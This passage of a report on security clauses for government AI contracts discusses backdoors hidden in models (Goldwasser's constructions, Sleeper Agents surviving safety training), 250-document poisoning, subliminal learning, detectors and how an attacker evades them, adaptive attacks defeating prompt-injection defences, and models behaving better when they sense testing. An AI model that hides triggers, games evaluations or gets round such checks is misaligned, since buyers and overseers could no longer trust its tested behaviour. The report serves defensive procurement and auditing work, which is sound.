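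"Vulnerability" is just as hard to define. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) was written for NIST to give the field a common vocabulary. It sorts attacks on generative AI mainly by the attacker's goal: disrupting the service (availability), making it produce wrong output (integrity), obtaining private information (privacy) or getting round the owner's restrictions (misuse). Its index lists prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the developer's, under all four. That is reasonable in a classification of goals, but a buyer counting vulnerabilities can't tell from it whether a model open to prompt injection has one or four.

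A jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to produce something its owner has forbidden, is even harder to classify. Suppose a claimant gets the chatbot to draft a false letter from a landlord by pretending to need it for a novel. The agency may call this a flaw that the integrator should fix at its own expense. The developer of the base model may call it misuse and blame the claimant. The integrator may say its documentation warned that determined users can bypass the restrictions, so the agency accepted a known limit when it signed the contract.

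All three positions are defensible. Vassilev and colleagues class jailbreaks as misuse, but they define misuse by reference to the owner's restrictions, so the same letter from a model without those restrictions would not count as misuse. Booth and colleagues tell suppliers to include model vulnerabilities in their disclosure policies and, in the next line, to make users aware of models' "inherent limitations", so a supplier could treat the jailbreak as either. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy would not cover bad advice to claimants with savings, because it leaves out failures, such as inaccuracy, that involve no attacker.

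A clause requiring a "robust" model must specify what the model should be robust against. Vassilev and colleagues point to theoretical results suggesting that fully robust systems may be impossible without extra assumptions, and they warn that making a model more robust can make it less accurate. They don't set an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the use. Published results on defences are often impossible to compare because researchers test them under different assumptions. The agency would therefore have to set its own thresholds. It might require that no more than 1% of 2,000 attempts from an agreed set of attacks succeed, and that the chatbot still answer 95% of a set of genuine questions correctly (these figures are invented). An auditor could check whether the chatbot met those thresholds, but passing would be much weaker evidence of protection against attacks outside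 the set, since new defences often look strong until someone tries an attack that their designers didn't foresee.

Even the term "component" is unclear when applied to AI. A software package has a name and a version, but a dataset may be only a list of links to files on other people's servers. An attacker who buys one of the linked domains can change the dataset's contents without changing its name. Booth and colleagues also count reward models (which score a model's answers during training), add-on layers and configuration settings as AI components. Which of these a list must include was in question again in 2026, when the G7 agencies tried to settle the fields.

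"Secure by design" is most precise when it applies to the system around the model. A language model receives its instructions and its data through the same channel, so it can mistake one for the other, and Vassilev and colleagues say current defences don't stop every attack. They suggest treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the harm its output can do. For example, the integrator could prevent the chatbot's model from opening claims records or sending email, and an auditor can check those permissions. Restricting permissions won't improve the chatbot's advice, but it would reduce the damage from a successful jailbreak.

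### The Army asks for an AI bill of materials

The US Army faced these problems as a buyer. In 2023 Young Bang, a senior acquisition official, said the Army was "toying with the notion" of asking vendors for an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which is an SBOM extended to models and datasets. ExecutiveGov reported that the purpose was to find security risks in vendors' algorithms. In remarks that AFCEA published, Bang anticipated the vendors' objection that, depending on what the Army requested, it might hold "the ingredients to potentially backward engineer their algorithm".

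The Army then asked companies how to produce AIBOMs for Project Linchpin, its programme for supplying AI to intelligence, cyber and electronic warfare systems. *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), by the security company Trail of Bits, describes a three-part proposal. The vendor would supply an SBOM for the software used to build and test the model. It would also describe the model itself, including its architecture, training data, training settings and intended use, and record the data's lineage, meaning which earlier datasets it came from.

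Trail of Bits liked the idea but found gaps. The list left out specialised chips, which can have their own flaws, and it would miss dependence on models that run as online services. A fixed list also could not show whether an attacker had controlled the order in which the model saw its training data, a possible form of data poisoning (tampering with training data to make the model misbehave). There was also nowhere to look up known flaws in the listed components. The proposed databases of AI flaws lacked "a strong definition of what an AI/ML vulnerability is", and practical tools for tracing data automatically were "still years away". In 2024 the Army could have read an AIBOM, but it could not have searched it for known vulnerabilities the way an SBOM can be searched for Log4j.

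On 22 April 2024 Bang told reporters that the Army would ask for an "AI summary card" instead of an AI bill of materials. *Army may swap AI bill of materials for simpler baseball cards* (Demarest, 2024) quotes him as saying that the card would have "certain stats about the algorithm" and its intended usage, and would be less threatening to companies' intellectual property. Breaking Defense attributed the change to "industry outcry". Bharat Patel, who led Linchpin, told reporters that the Army still needed to know how the original model was trained, who had touched it and whether anyone could have poisoned it. The card Bang described would not provide any of that information.

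The companies' worry was partly fair, since a model's architecture and training settings could help a competitor. A hash of the delivered weights or the name of the open-weight model a vendor started from would reveal much less. The Army could perhaps have kept those two items and dropped the rest.

The Army turned to a broader plan instead. On 31 July it asked vendors to comment on the first version of an AI Layered Defense Framework, according to Federal News Network's *Army wraps up 100-day sprint, plots next steps for AI*. The U.S. Army's *PEO Enterprise hot technology of 2025* describes the framework as still in development under a 500-day plan. In August 2024 the Army issued its *Software Bill of Materials Policy* (2024), which required SBOMs for ordinary software. These were probably easier to demand because suppliers already had standard formats and tools for them, and buyers could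 check them against a public register.

### What defence certification can and can't fix

Even if the Army had got its AIBOMs, someone would still have had to check them. Schoemaker's study of defence cybersecurity contracts suggests how that might have gone. At first the defence department let suppliers declare themselves secure. A 2019 audit of nine contractors found that they were missing many required controls, including some of the most basic. The department then introduced its three levels of confidence and proposed the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which most suppliers would have needed an on-site check before they could bid.

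Suppliers complained about the burden. Frank Kendall, who later became secretary of the Air Force, objected that private auditors would decide who could compete for contracts, which he considered the government's job. After 850 public comments, the department cut back the planned audits but kept moving away from self-assessment. The later draft rule covered more than 80,000 companies, and the department planned to require certification for almost all of them. It had reason to, because a 2022 report on audits of 117 suppliers had found hundreds of requirements they still didn't meet.

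Schoemaker is fairly hopeful about outside auditors for AI, and points to the federal programme for approving cloud services, in which an auditor examines and reports on a single product and the government makes the final decision. AI systems often arrive as single products too, so auditing them might be manageable.

That seems right about the workload, but defence auditors also had a written list of controls to check against, which allowed government assessors to contradict the perfect score LOGZONE had given itself. An auditor deciding whether a model was "secure by design" would first have to invent the list, and a second auditor might invent a different one. Certification helps with suppliers that overstate their compliance, but it doesn't help much when nobody has agreed what compliance is.

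### Can someone fill in a vague standard later?

A defender of the 2023 and 2024 documents could answer that cybersecurity rules were also vague at first. The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 told agencies to run information security programmes and left NIST to work out the details. According to Schoemaker, NIST then sorted systems by how much harm a breach could do, set minimum requirements in 17 areas and published a catalogue of specific controls. Agencies later wrote the requirements into contracts. A broad principle lets people start in roughly the right direction before they know enough to write good tests, and it avoids writing a bad test into law.

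There were plans to do the same for AI. Booth and colleagues say that NIST might add examples of how to carry out each task. In slides for a NIST workshop, Spring (2024) proposed adding the new practices for generative AI to the common attestation form, which would have turned at least some of them into signed promises.

But the 2002 law named the body that would fill in the details, and it obliged agencies to act. The AI documents did less of both. Vassilev and colleagues say their taxonomy is voluntary and sets no legal standard. M-24-18 did bind agencies, but it left each one to define a serious AI incident, so a vendor with ten federal customers could have faced ten definitions. The cybersecurity precedent was also slow, as defence suppliers didn't have to meet the standards until 2017, fifteen years after the law, and the department only set training requirements for its own staff in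 2020.

A government can also withdraw a vague standard before anyone has specified what it requires. M-24-18 applied to most new AI contracts only if the agency invited bids from late March 2025 onwards. OMB replaced it in April 2025 with another memo, M-25-22. The White House later dropped the common attestation that Spring had wanted to extend.

Vague wording is therefore a reasonable start if the contract also specifies who will make it precise and by when. The benefits agency could keep "secure by design" as a general duty and attach a schedule that the two sides revise every year. The first version might require a hash for every model file, notice before anyone changes a model, permissions that block the language model from accessing claims records, and a passing score on an agreed set of jailbreak tests. It would omit a lot, but the integrator would know what counted as a breach in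 the meantime.

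## 2022 to 2026: Flaws in trained models that buyers cannot yet count

Nobody can verify a supplier's warranty that a model is free of vulnerabilities, though a buyer might prefer one to the work of agreeing on a schedule of tests. For some simple kinds of model, there is a mathematical proof that no practical test could verify such a warranty, and for the rest, the available tests miss too much.

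### A backdoor that no practical test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider whether a bank could detect a backdoor in a loan approval model that it paid an outside company to train. The bank can check the model's accuracy fairly easily by running it on applications the company has never seen. But the company may have built in a backdoor and may be selling applicants a way to get their loans approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they ask for.

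The proof concerns classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories, here +1 for "approve" and −1 for "reject". Honest training produces a classifier h, while dishonest training produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input x and compute a slightly altered input x′ that flips the answer, so that h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell h̃ from h, where "efficient" means roughly that the running time stays manageable as the model grows. Any such test would flag honest classifiers almost exactly as often as backdoored ones. Someone with unlimited computing time could still find the backdoor, so the guarantee depends on the strength of the underlying cryptography, which is of the kind that already protects people's bank details.

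Goldwasser and colleagues give two main constructions. The first works on any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The attacker adds a mechanism that checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message, and overrides the classifier's answer if it is. Running the model on test cases won't expose the mechanism, because finding an input that triggers it would require forging a signature. Someone who reads the weights might notice it, though, because the construction does not hide it.

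The second construction hides the backdoor even from a buyer who holds all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer, whose answer is the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)).

The developer draws the numbers gᵢ at random and trains only the wᵢ. A dishonest developer follows the same procedure on the client's own data, but draws the gᵢ from a slightly rigged distribution. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the answer. The rigged numbers look random to anyone without the key, and telling them from properly drawn ones would be as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

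A buyer who relies on documents would miss this, because even if the bank demanded the training code, the data and the random numbers, all of it would look right. The bank could protect itself by supplying the random numbers and insisting on a mathematical proof that the company ran the agreed procedure. But Goldwasser and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps much less when the buyer is paying for expertise as well as computing power, because there is no agreed procedure to check against.

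The result has limits that matter for the benefits chatbot. It covers classifiers, not language models that write text, and its fully hidden version covers only very simple networks. The 2022 paper leaves open whether the hidden backdoor would survive if developers adjusted all the weights after a random start, as they normally do. The attacker also has to control the weights or the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think that an attacker who only poisons the training data would probably leave detectable traces. The proof provides no evidence of how many real models contain a backdoor, if any do.

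According to the survey in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), later theory suggests that some backdoors can be hidden and others can be found. Choudhary and colleagues extended the hidden kind to pre-trained image models, and Bogdanov and colleagues proved that for one class of deep networks even unlimited computing time would not reveal it. Kaneko argues that data poisoning is different, because if a network can learn a trigger from poisoned examples, an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. So it matters who the agency is worried about. A dishonest developer of the base model might be able to hide a backdoor from everyone, whereas an outsider who slipped pages into the training data has probably left something an auditor could find.

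### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gets 15% of sums wrong. To compute x + y safely, a user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results, so that u cancels out. The user repeats this with fresh random numbers and takes the most common answer. An attacker who had corrupted the sum x + y in particular gains nothing, because the program never receives that pair of numbers.

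The same idea can clean a model without access to its weights or trust in its supplier. It requires the correct answers to have a simple mathematical structure, and the proofs cover cases where they are close to a linear function, a polynomial or something like a shallow decision tree. A model that predicts an amount from a few figures on a form might qualify, but the chatbot wouldn't, because there is no obvious way to break "can I claim if I have savings and a part-time job?" into random other questions whose answers combine into the right one. The paper presents its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could one day work on real models.

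The more obvious remedy, training the model further, has a poor record. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the best-known experiment, "Sleeper Agents" (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained backdoors into language models and then applied the standard safety training of the time. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good examples, training on human ratings, and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model out of it. In some cases adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, so they looked safe in evaluation while the backdoor still worked.

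Specialised methods have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites work in which adversarial training aimed at a model's internal activity removed backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger. Still, a supplier's claim that it has retrained a model to remove a problem is only weak evidence that the problem is gone.

### How little an attacker needs

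Most earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that would be an impractical amount of text, so bigger models seemed safer. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by pre-training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, then had a trigger phrase and gibberish. If the attack worked, the model would write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

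The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and again found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data.

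This finding has limits. A model that writes gibberish is a nuisance but of little use to a fraudster. The largest models tested were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Further training on clean data also slowly weakened another planted backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German.

If clean and poisoned documents were about the same length, a reviewer who read 10,000 random documents from the largest dataset would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. A supplier could honestly describe every source it used, with sizes and dates, without either it or the buyer knowing that the poisoned documents were there.

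Reading every document might not be enough either. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe and partly explain. The experiment goes like this:

1. The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
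3. They fine-tune a "student" model on about 10,000 of these lists.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In some cases, the student model names cats far more often after this training than before, although the training data contained only numbers. A filter for offensive or suspicious content would have passed every line of that data.

Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. In one test, training raised how often an open-weight model would name wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%, but the trained model did so only 12.9% of the time when they left out the standard instructions that had accompanied the training examples. The effect also depended on the fine-tuning method, appearing when they trained a small add-on file and disappearing when they changed all the model's weights.

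That is reassuring about the benefits chatbot, because its integrator changed all the weights, but less so for a buyer whose supplier fine-tunes through another company's service. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. If a supplier trains on text that another model wrote, the buyer should ask which model wrote it, because scanning the text may not reveal the traits it passes on from that model.

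### What detectors could find in 2026

Detectors improved in 2026, mostly on small models with backdoors that researchers had planted themselves.

| Detector | Tested on | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger in the Haystack (Microsoft) | Language models with 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Khilar's weight-reading method | Two small language models | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
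| *TokenScanner* (2026) | Add-on files for image generators | 96.6% | 11% |

Microsoft's scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. It samples text from the suspect model to try to recover fragments of the poisoned examples. The figures in the table are for backdoors that always produce the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that for backdoors that made a model write insecure code, where the output varies more, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. It concludes that the scanner can't certify a large frontier model. Thirteen clean models is also a small sample, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about one chance in twenty of flagging none of them.

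The sampling step can also reveal almost nothing about a backdoor. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a model whose trigger was a style of writing, obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, rather than a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor.

Khilar's method examines the suspect model's weights without running the model. It subtracts the weights of the original base model, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed. It then measures how strongly that change acts on each word fragment the model can read (49,152 in one case) and compares the result with a handful of harmless fine-tunes of the same base. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first. An auditor could try likely phrases containing that word within minutes.

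Khilar then tested the method against an attacker who knows how it works and adds a penalty during training to suppress the telltale signal. The method recovered nothing at any setting, while the backdoor still worked every time. The method also needs a base model the auditor trusts. For the chatbot, it might reveal a backdoor that the integrator had added, but one already in the downloaded model would cancel out in the subtraction. Model size is another difficulty. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion; a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

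When backdoors are rare, the false-alarm rate in the last row of the table means that most alarms will be false. Suppose a buyer scans 1,000 add-on files, of which 10 (an invented figure) contain a backdoor. At *TokenScanner*'s rates, the scan would catch nine or ten of those but also flag about 108 harmless files, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. That's tolerable if someone can check each alarm by trying the suggested trigger, but a contract that let the buyer reject any flagged model would mostly punish innocent suppliers.

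A scan is probably still worth requiring, because a hit gives the agency something to test. The supplier should name the tool, its version and the model scanned. If the tool finds nothing, the supplier should report that result without claiming that the model contains no backdoor, because no scanner available in 2026 supports that claim.

### Defences that hold until someone attacks them properly

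Unlike backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections work on models that nobody has tampered with. Suppliers often respond by adding a defence and reporting its test results.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 such defences. Most of the papers that introduced them had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with a fixed list of known attacks or with automated attacks that did not account for how the defence worked. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, using a lot of computing power, and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants.

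Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, try to stop prompt injection by making the trusted instructions more prominent. The attack success rate was as low as 1% for a standard set of fixed attacks but over 95% for an adaptive search. Participants in the competition found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

The researchers assumed a determined attacker with ample resources, and they tested each defence alone, whereas a careful supplier would combine several. An agency might reasonably decide that few people will put that much effort into making a benefits chatbot misbehave, particularly if it can't open anyone's records. The result still undermines acceptance tests that use an agreed list of attacks. If the contract allows 1% of attempts to succeed, a defence like Spotlighting could pass at delivery and then fail almost every time against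 someone who had studied it.

The agency could add a second test with no fixed list. It would pay skilled testers for a set number of hours, tell them how the defence works and let them change tactics as they go. The result would be something like "six testers, 200 hours, first success after nine hours" (invented figures). A buyer could compare such results between suppliers, and they would better indicate how much effort an attack takes, which is what the buyer wants to know. The test still wouldn't count all the flaws, because the testers stop when their paid hours run out.

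Some models also show signs of identifying when they are probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it does so, a good result in an acceptance test may be a poor predictor of how it will behave towards the public.

### What the public registers cover

Even a perfect detector would help other buyers only if someone recorded what it found. The CVE register works well for the software around a model, and the agency can look up its serving library there by name and version. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports a typical case in which researchers at the firm Alt Security found dozens of flaws in tools built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants connect to other systems. These flaws are programming errors in named products, each with a maker who can fix it. Alt Security said that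 makers had released fixes for the five flaws it had made public, but that many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed.

The model itself fits the register badly. A base model has a name and usually a version, so in principle someone who found a backdoor in it could publish a record. But developers may have derived hundreds of other models from it under other names, and a search for those names would miss the record. A jailbreak has no clear boundaries either. It may work on several models from different companies, some of the time, and stop working if someone rephrases it. Lai and Spring's proposal to give AI flaws CVE numbers works only if people agree on what the flaw is and which versions have it. For the chatbot, the position is roughly this:

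| Flaw | Would a search of the register find it? | Who could fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Bug in the serving library | Yes, once someone has published a record | The library's maintainers |
| Bug in the web application | Probably not, since it has only one customer | The integrator |
| Backdoor in the downloaded base model | Only if someone has found it and published a record for that model | The model's developer, or the integrator by switching models |
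| Jailbreak | Rarely, and the parties may dispute that it is a flaw | The integrator or the developer, usually only in part |
| Bad advice to claimants with savings | No | The integrator, if it can find the cause |

An empty search result therefore carries some information about the serving library and almost none about the fine-tuned model.

### The flood of recorded flaws

The register contained little about models, but it was quickly gaining entries on flaws in other products. It added more than 100,000 entries between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025, according to the US security company VulnCheck, cited in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French site Clubic. VulnCheck said researchers had found most of these flaws with the help of AI.

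In February 2026, FIRST, an international body for incident response teams, predicted about 59,000 CVE records for the year, and in June it raised the figure to about 66,000. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reports that the forecasters attributed the increase to changes in how people find and report flaws, and saw no general decline in software quality. Most of the flaws already existed, so a product could have had a clean record in January and a bad one in November without any change to its code.

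Attackers have exploited only a small share of the vulnerabilities that researchers have found. Greig (2026) reports in *Google* that Google's researchers counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Over the same eight months, the number of flaws disclosed each month rose from 5,045 to 10,740. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports a similarly low share for flaws found by AI.

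Fixes have not kept up. Since April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given outside researchers and companies access to its strongest models to look for flaws in important software. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, sets out what VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity found in the project's public ledger in early November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
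| Findings claimed | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public ledger | 7,349 |
| Of those, real and distinct | 5,276 |
| Reported to maintainers, not yet marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the confirmed flaws. Between September and November, the project added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

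Human checking causes part of the delay. In October Anthropic said it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities by hand. It has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, so the checking falls to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. By early November he had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities.

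Garrity's reading is harsh, and the ledger is incomplete. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that it covers only open-source projects. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly fixes a flaw in its own product, the fix doesn't appear in the ledger. The share of flaws fixed across the whole project may therefore be much higher. But the open-source figures are the relevant ones for the benefits chatbot, because its serving library and most of the packages underneath come from projects like these.

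### What "no known vulnerabilities" promises

Suppose the agency's contract says that on delivery "the product shall contain no known vulnerabilities". This seems less demanding than "free of vulnerabilities", since it covers only flaws that somebody has already found.

The clause doesn't specify who must know about a flaw for it to count as "known". Anthropic and the maintainers who received the reports know about the 4,866 unfixed flaws in the Glasswing ledger, and Alt Security and the recipients of its private reports know about the flaws it found, but the integrator may not have heard of any of them. If "known" means published in the CVE register, the integrator can check, but it would be allowed to leave out an unpublished flaw that its own engineers found last week. If "known" means known to anyone, the integrator can't honestly sign, because it has no way to check for flaws that were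 reported privately to others.

The date matters more than it used to. In August the register gained about 350 records a day, so an integrator that searched on Friday and delivered on Monday would have missed around a thousand. Most would concern other products, but a chatbot that depends on hundreds of packages has a fair chance of matching a new record before long.

Read strictly, the clause puts nearly every supplier in breach on delivery or soon after, usually over flaws that no attacker will ever use. Suppliers will either sign anyway or negotiate so many exceptions that little of the promise remains. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft analysis, finds that real attacks concentrate on a small subset of recorded flaws, which suggests limiting the promise to flaws that attackers are using or could reach. EU law similarly refers to "known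 exploitable vulnerabilities".

A narrower clause still needs a list to refer to, and the obvious choice, CISA's catalogue of flaws that it has confirmed attackers are using, has gaps. In November 2026 attackers began exploiting five flaws in OpenEMR, a free medical records system, within 24 hours of the flaws receiving CVE numbers. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) found that nearly four weeks later, none of OpenEMR's flaws was in CISA's catalogue. VulnCheck, which had watched the attacks on decoy servers, listed the flaws in its own free catalogue. A hospital whose contract named only CISA's catalogue would have had no claim against its supplier over these flaws.

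For the language model the clause fails in the opposite way, because it is too easy to satisfy. No register lists the fine-tuned model's flaws, so the integrator can truthfully say that it knows of none. A backdoor from 250 poisoned documents would not make the statement false. Worse, the clause rewards a supplier for not looking, since one that pays for thorough testing will learn of flaws that it then has to declare. The agency could avoid this by asking for a disclosure as well as a promise:

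> On delivery, the supplier shall give the buyer a dated list of every vulnerability it knows of in the product, from any source, and state whether an attacker could reach each one. The product shall contain no reachable vulnerability listed in either of the two named catalogues of exploited flaws. For each model, the supplier shall list the security tests carried out, who ran them and for how long, what they found, and which kinds of attack nobody tested.

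The last sentence applies the idea of a known unknown to testing. It requires a supplier that has tested nothing to say so in writing, though the agency won't learn from this how many flaws the model has.

### What "patched within 30 days" promises

A second common clause requires the supplier to fix vulnerabilities within 30 days. But even flaws that attackers are known to be using take a median of 87 days to patch, according to a Moody's report covered by Poireault (2026) in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. At least half of these flaws would therefore miss the 30-day deadline by 57 days or more.

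But 30 days can also be far too long. The attacks on OpenEMR began within a day. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that finding from the security company Rapid7. *The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) seems to contradict it. Of the 1,656 flaws it analysed from CISA's catalogue, attackers had exploited only about 30% within 30 days of publication, and they took more than a year to exploit 47%.

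The two figures measure different things. Rapid7's comes from a report on the third quarter of 2026. Heaton measures the time until exploitation was confirmed, for a catalogue that includes much older flaws. The OpenEMR case shows that confirmation can lag well behind the first attack, so Heaton's numbers probably overstate how long buyers have. They still suggest that old, unfixed flaws remain a large part of the problem, and a 30-day limit would help with those if suppliers kept to it.

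The clause also has to specify when the repair period begins. If it begins when someone publishes the flaw, the integrator may be in breach before the library's maintainers, who may have a few thousand other reports to read, can release a fix. If it begins when a fix becomes available, the integrator can meet the deadline, but the agency may run a vulnerable chatbot for months until then. One solution is to separate limiting the damage from fixing the flaw. The integrator might have two days to install a fix or switch off the affected function if attackers are already using the flaw, and 30 days from the release of a fix for other reachable flaws.

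It isn't clear what a patch for the language model would be, because the model has no faulty line of code to replace. The integrator could retrain it, but the new weights may behave differently on questions unrelated to the flaw, so the agency would have to rerun all its acceptance tests. A filter that blocks the reported phrase is quick to add but usually easy to get round. If the fault is in the base model, its developer has no obligation to the integrator. Whichever remedy the integrator chooses, nobody can confirm that it worked in the way they can confirm that version 2.3.4 has replaced version 2.3.1.

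Deadlines for the model should therefore apply to actions that the agency can observe. The agency could require the integrator, within two days of a serious report, to withdraw the model's access to whatever it was misusing, return to the previous version or take the chatbot offline. Within 30 days, the integrator could have to supply a changed model or filter, along with results for the original attack, new variations on it by someone who didn't build the fix, and the full set of acceptance tests. The restrictions would stay in place if the variations still succeeded.

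## 2024 to 2026: Machine-readable records for models and datasets, and how complete they are

Nobody can yet count a model's flaws, but a buyer can ask where the model came from. An AIBOM records this in a form that software can search. A new standard for AIBOMs, an SBOM format called SPDX 3.0 with new sections for models and datasets, came out on 16 April 2024. Six days later, Young Bang told reporters that the Army would no longer ask for AIBOMs and would accept a summary card instead.

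### How the two main formats describe a model

SPDX and its main rival, CycloneDX, both began as formats for ordinary SBOMs. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, maintains SPDX, and CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations often prefer SPDX for tracking licences and provenance, and CycloneDX for managing vulnerabilities.

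SPDX 3.0 groups its fields into profiles. The AI profile covers a model's type, training, settings and known limits. The dataset profile covers where the data came from, how it was collected and cleaned, and whether it contains personal information. Every model, dataset and software package has its own identifier, and separate statements link them, for example by recording that the chatbot contains a particular model. A program can therefore start at the chatbot and follow the links to the agency's letters.

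CycloneDX lists a model alongside software packages and records details such as its settings and limitations. It lists datasets as components too, each with a hash and a link to its location. In *TAIBOM*, Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025) find the links between components too vague, because CycloneDX can show that one component depends on another but not that particular weights came from particular training code. SPDX 3.0 has a dataset profile with fields for a dataset's structure and origin, although they write that SPDX treats datasets as plain files without such fields.

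Suppliers can also add custom fields. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) extended CycloneDX with a hash of the model file and a description of the source datasets and who may access them. A buyer's tool may not support custom fields, so a contract should specify the format, its version and any additions.

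### How the SPDX fields were negotiated

The working group behind the SPDX extension formed in 2021 and held weekly online meetings that anyone could join. By May 2024, 92 people had taken part in its 82 meetings, though only 20 had attended more than six. According to Rajbahadur and colleagues, the group considered 103 possible fields and kept fewer than 40, of which 11 are required. To be kept, a field had to be relevant and practical to record, and the group had to agree that it was necessary.

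In early drafts, the group asked for much more. Practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such detailed records, and a full AIBOM for a self-driving car could have run to several gigabytes. The group mostly gave way. For example, it created one field for already documented biases instead of listing every possible form of bias.

Another compromise affects security. After discussions in Japan in 2022, the group merged model lineage and data lineage into a single field about how the data was collected, because it thought tracking them separately would discourage people from using the format. This makes an AIBOM easier to fill in but probably harder to search. The group has since drafted additions for version 3.1 that would record fine-tuning lineage more fully.

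Rajbahadur and colleagues also checked the format against several sets of rules. It had fields for 13 of the 14 kinds of information they drew from the EU AI Act's registration rules, but a supplier can't fill in a field if it doesn't know the answer. One of the ten practitioners the researchers interviewed, an executive in healthcare software, called the tracing of AI systems "a general mystery across the industry".

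### An AIBOM for the benefits chatbot

A shortened AIBOM for the chatbot's fine-tuned model might look like this (the details are invented). "Automatic" means a tool can take the entry from a file, a web page or a training log.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | benefits-lm 1.4 | Automatic |
| Hash of the weights | `9f3a…c41e` | Automatic, and the agency can recompute it |
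| Base model | openbase-8b, with its hash | Automatic if a tool logged the download, otherwise the supplier's word |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, from the base model's download page | Automatic |
| Training settings | Three passes through the data, changing all the weights | Automatic |
| Fine-tuning data | 48,000 agency letters from 2019 to 2025, with a hash of the file | Automatic |
| Preparation of the letters | The integrator removed names and claim numbers | Supplier's word |
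| Known limitations | Unreliable on claims that involve savings | Supplier's word |
| Sources of the base model's training data | "Public web pages and licensed text", with no list or hash | Unknown |
| Other models whose output the base model learned from | No information | Unknown |

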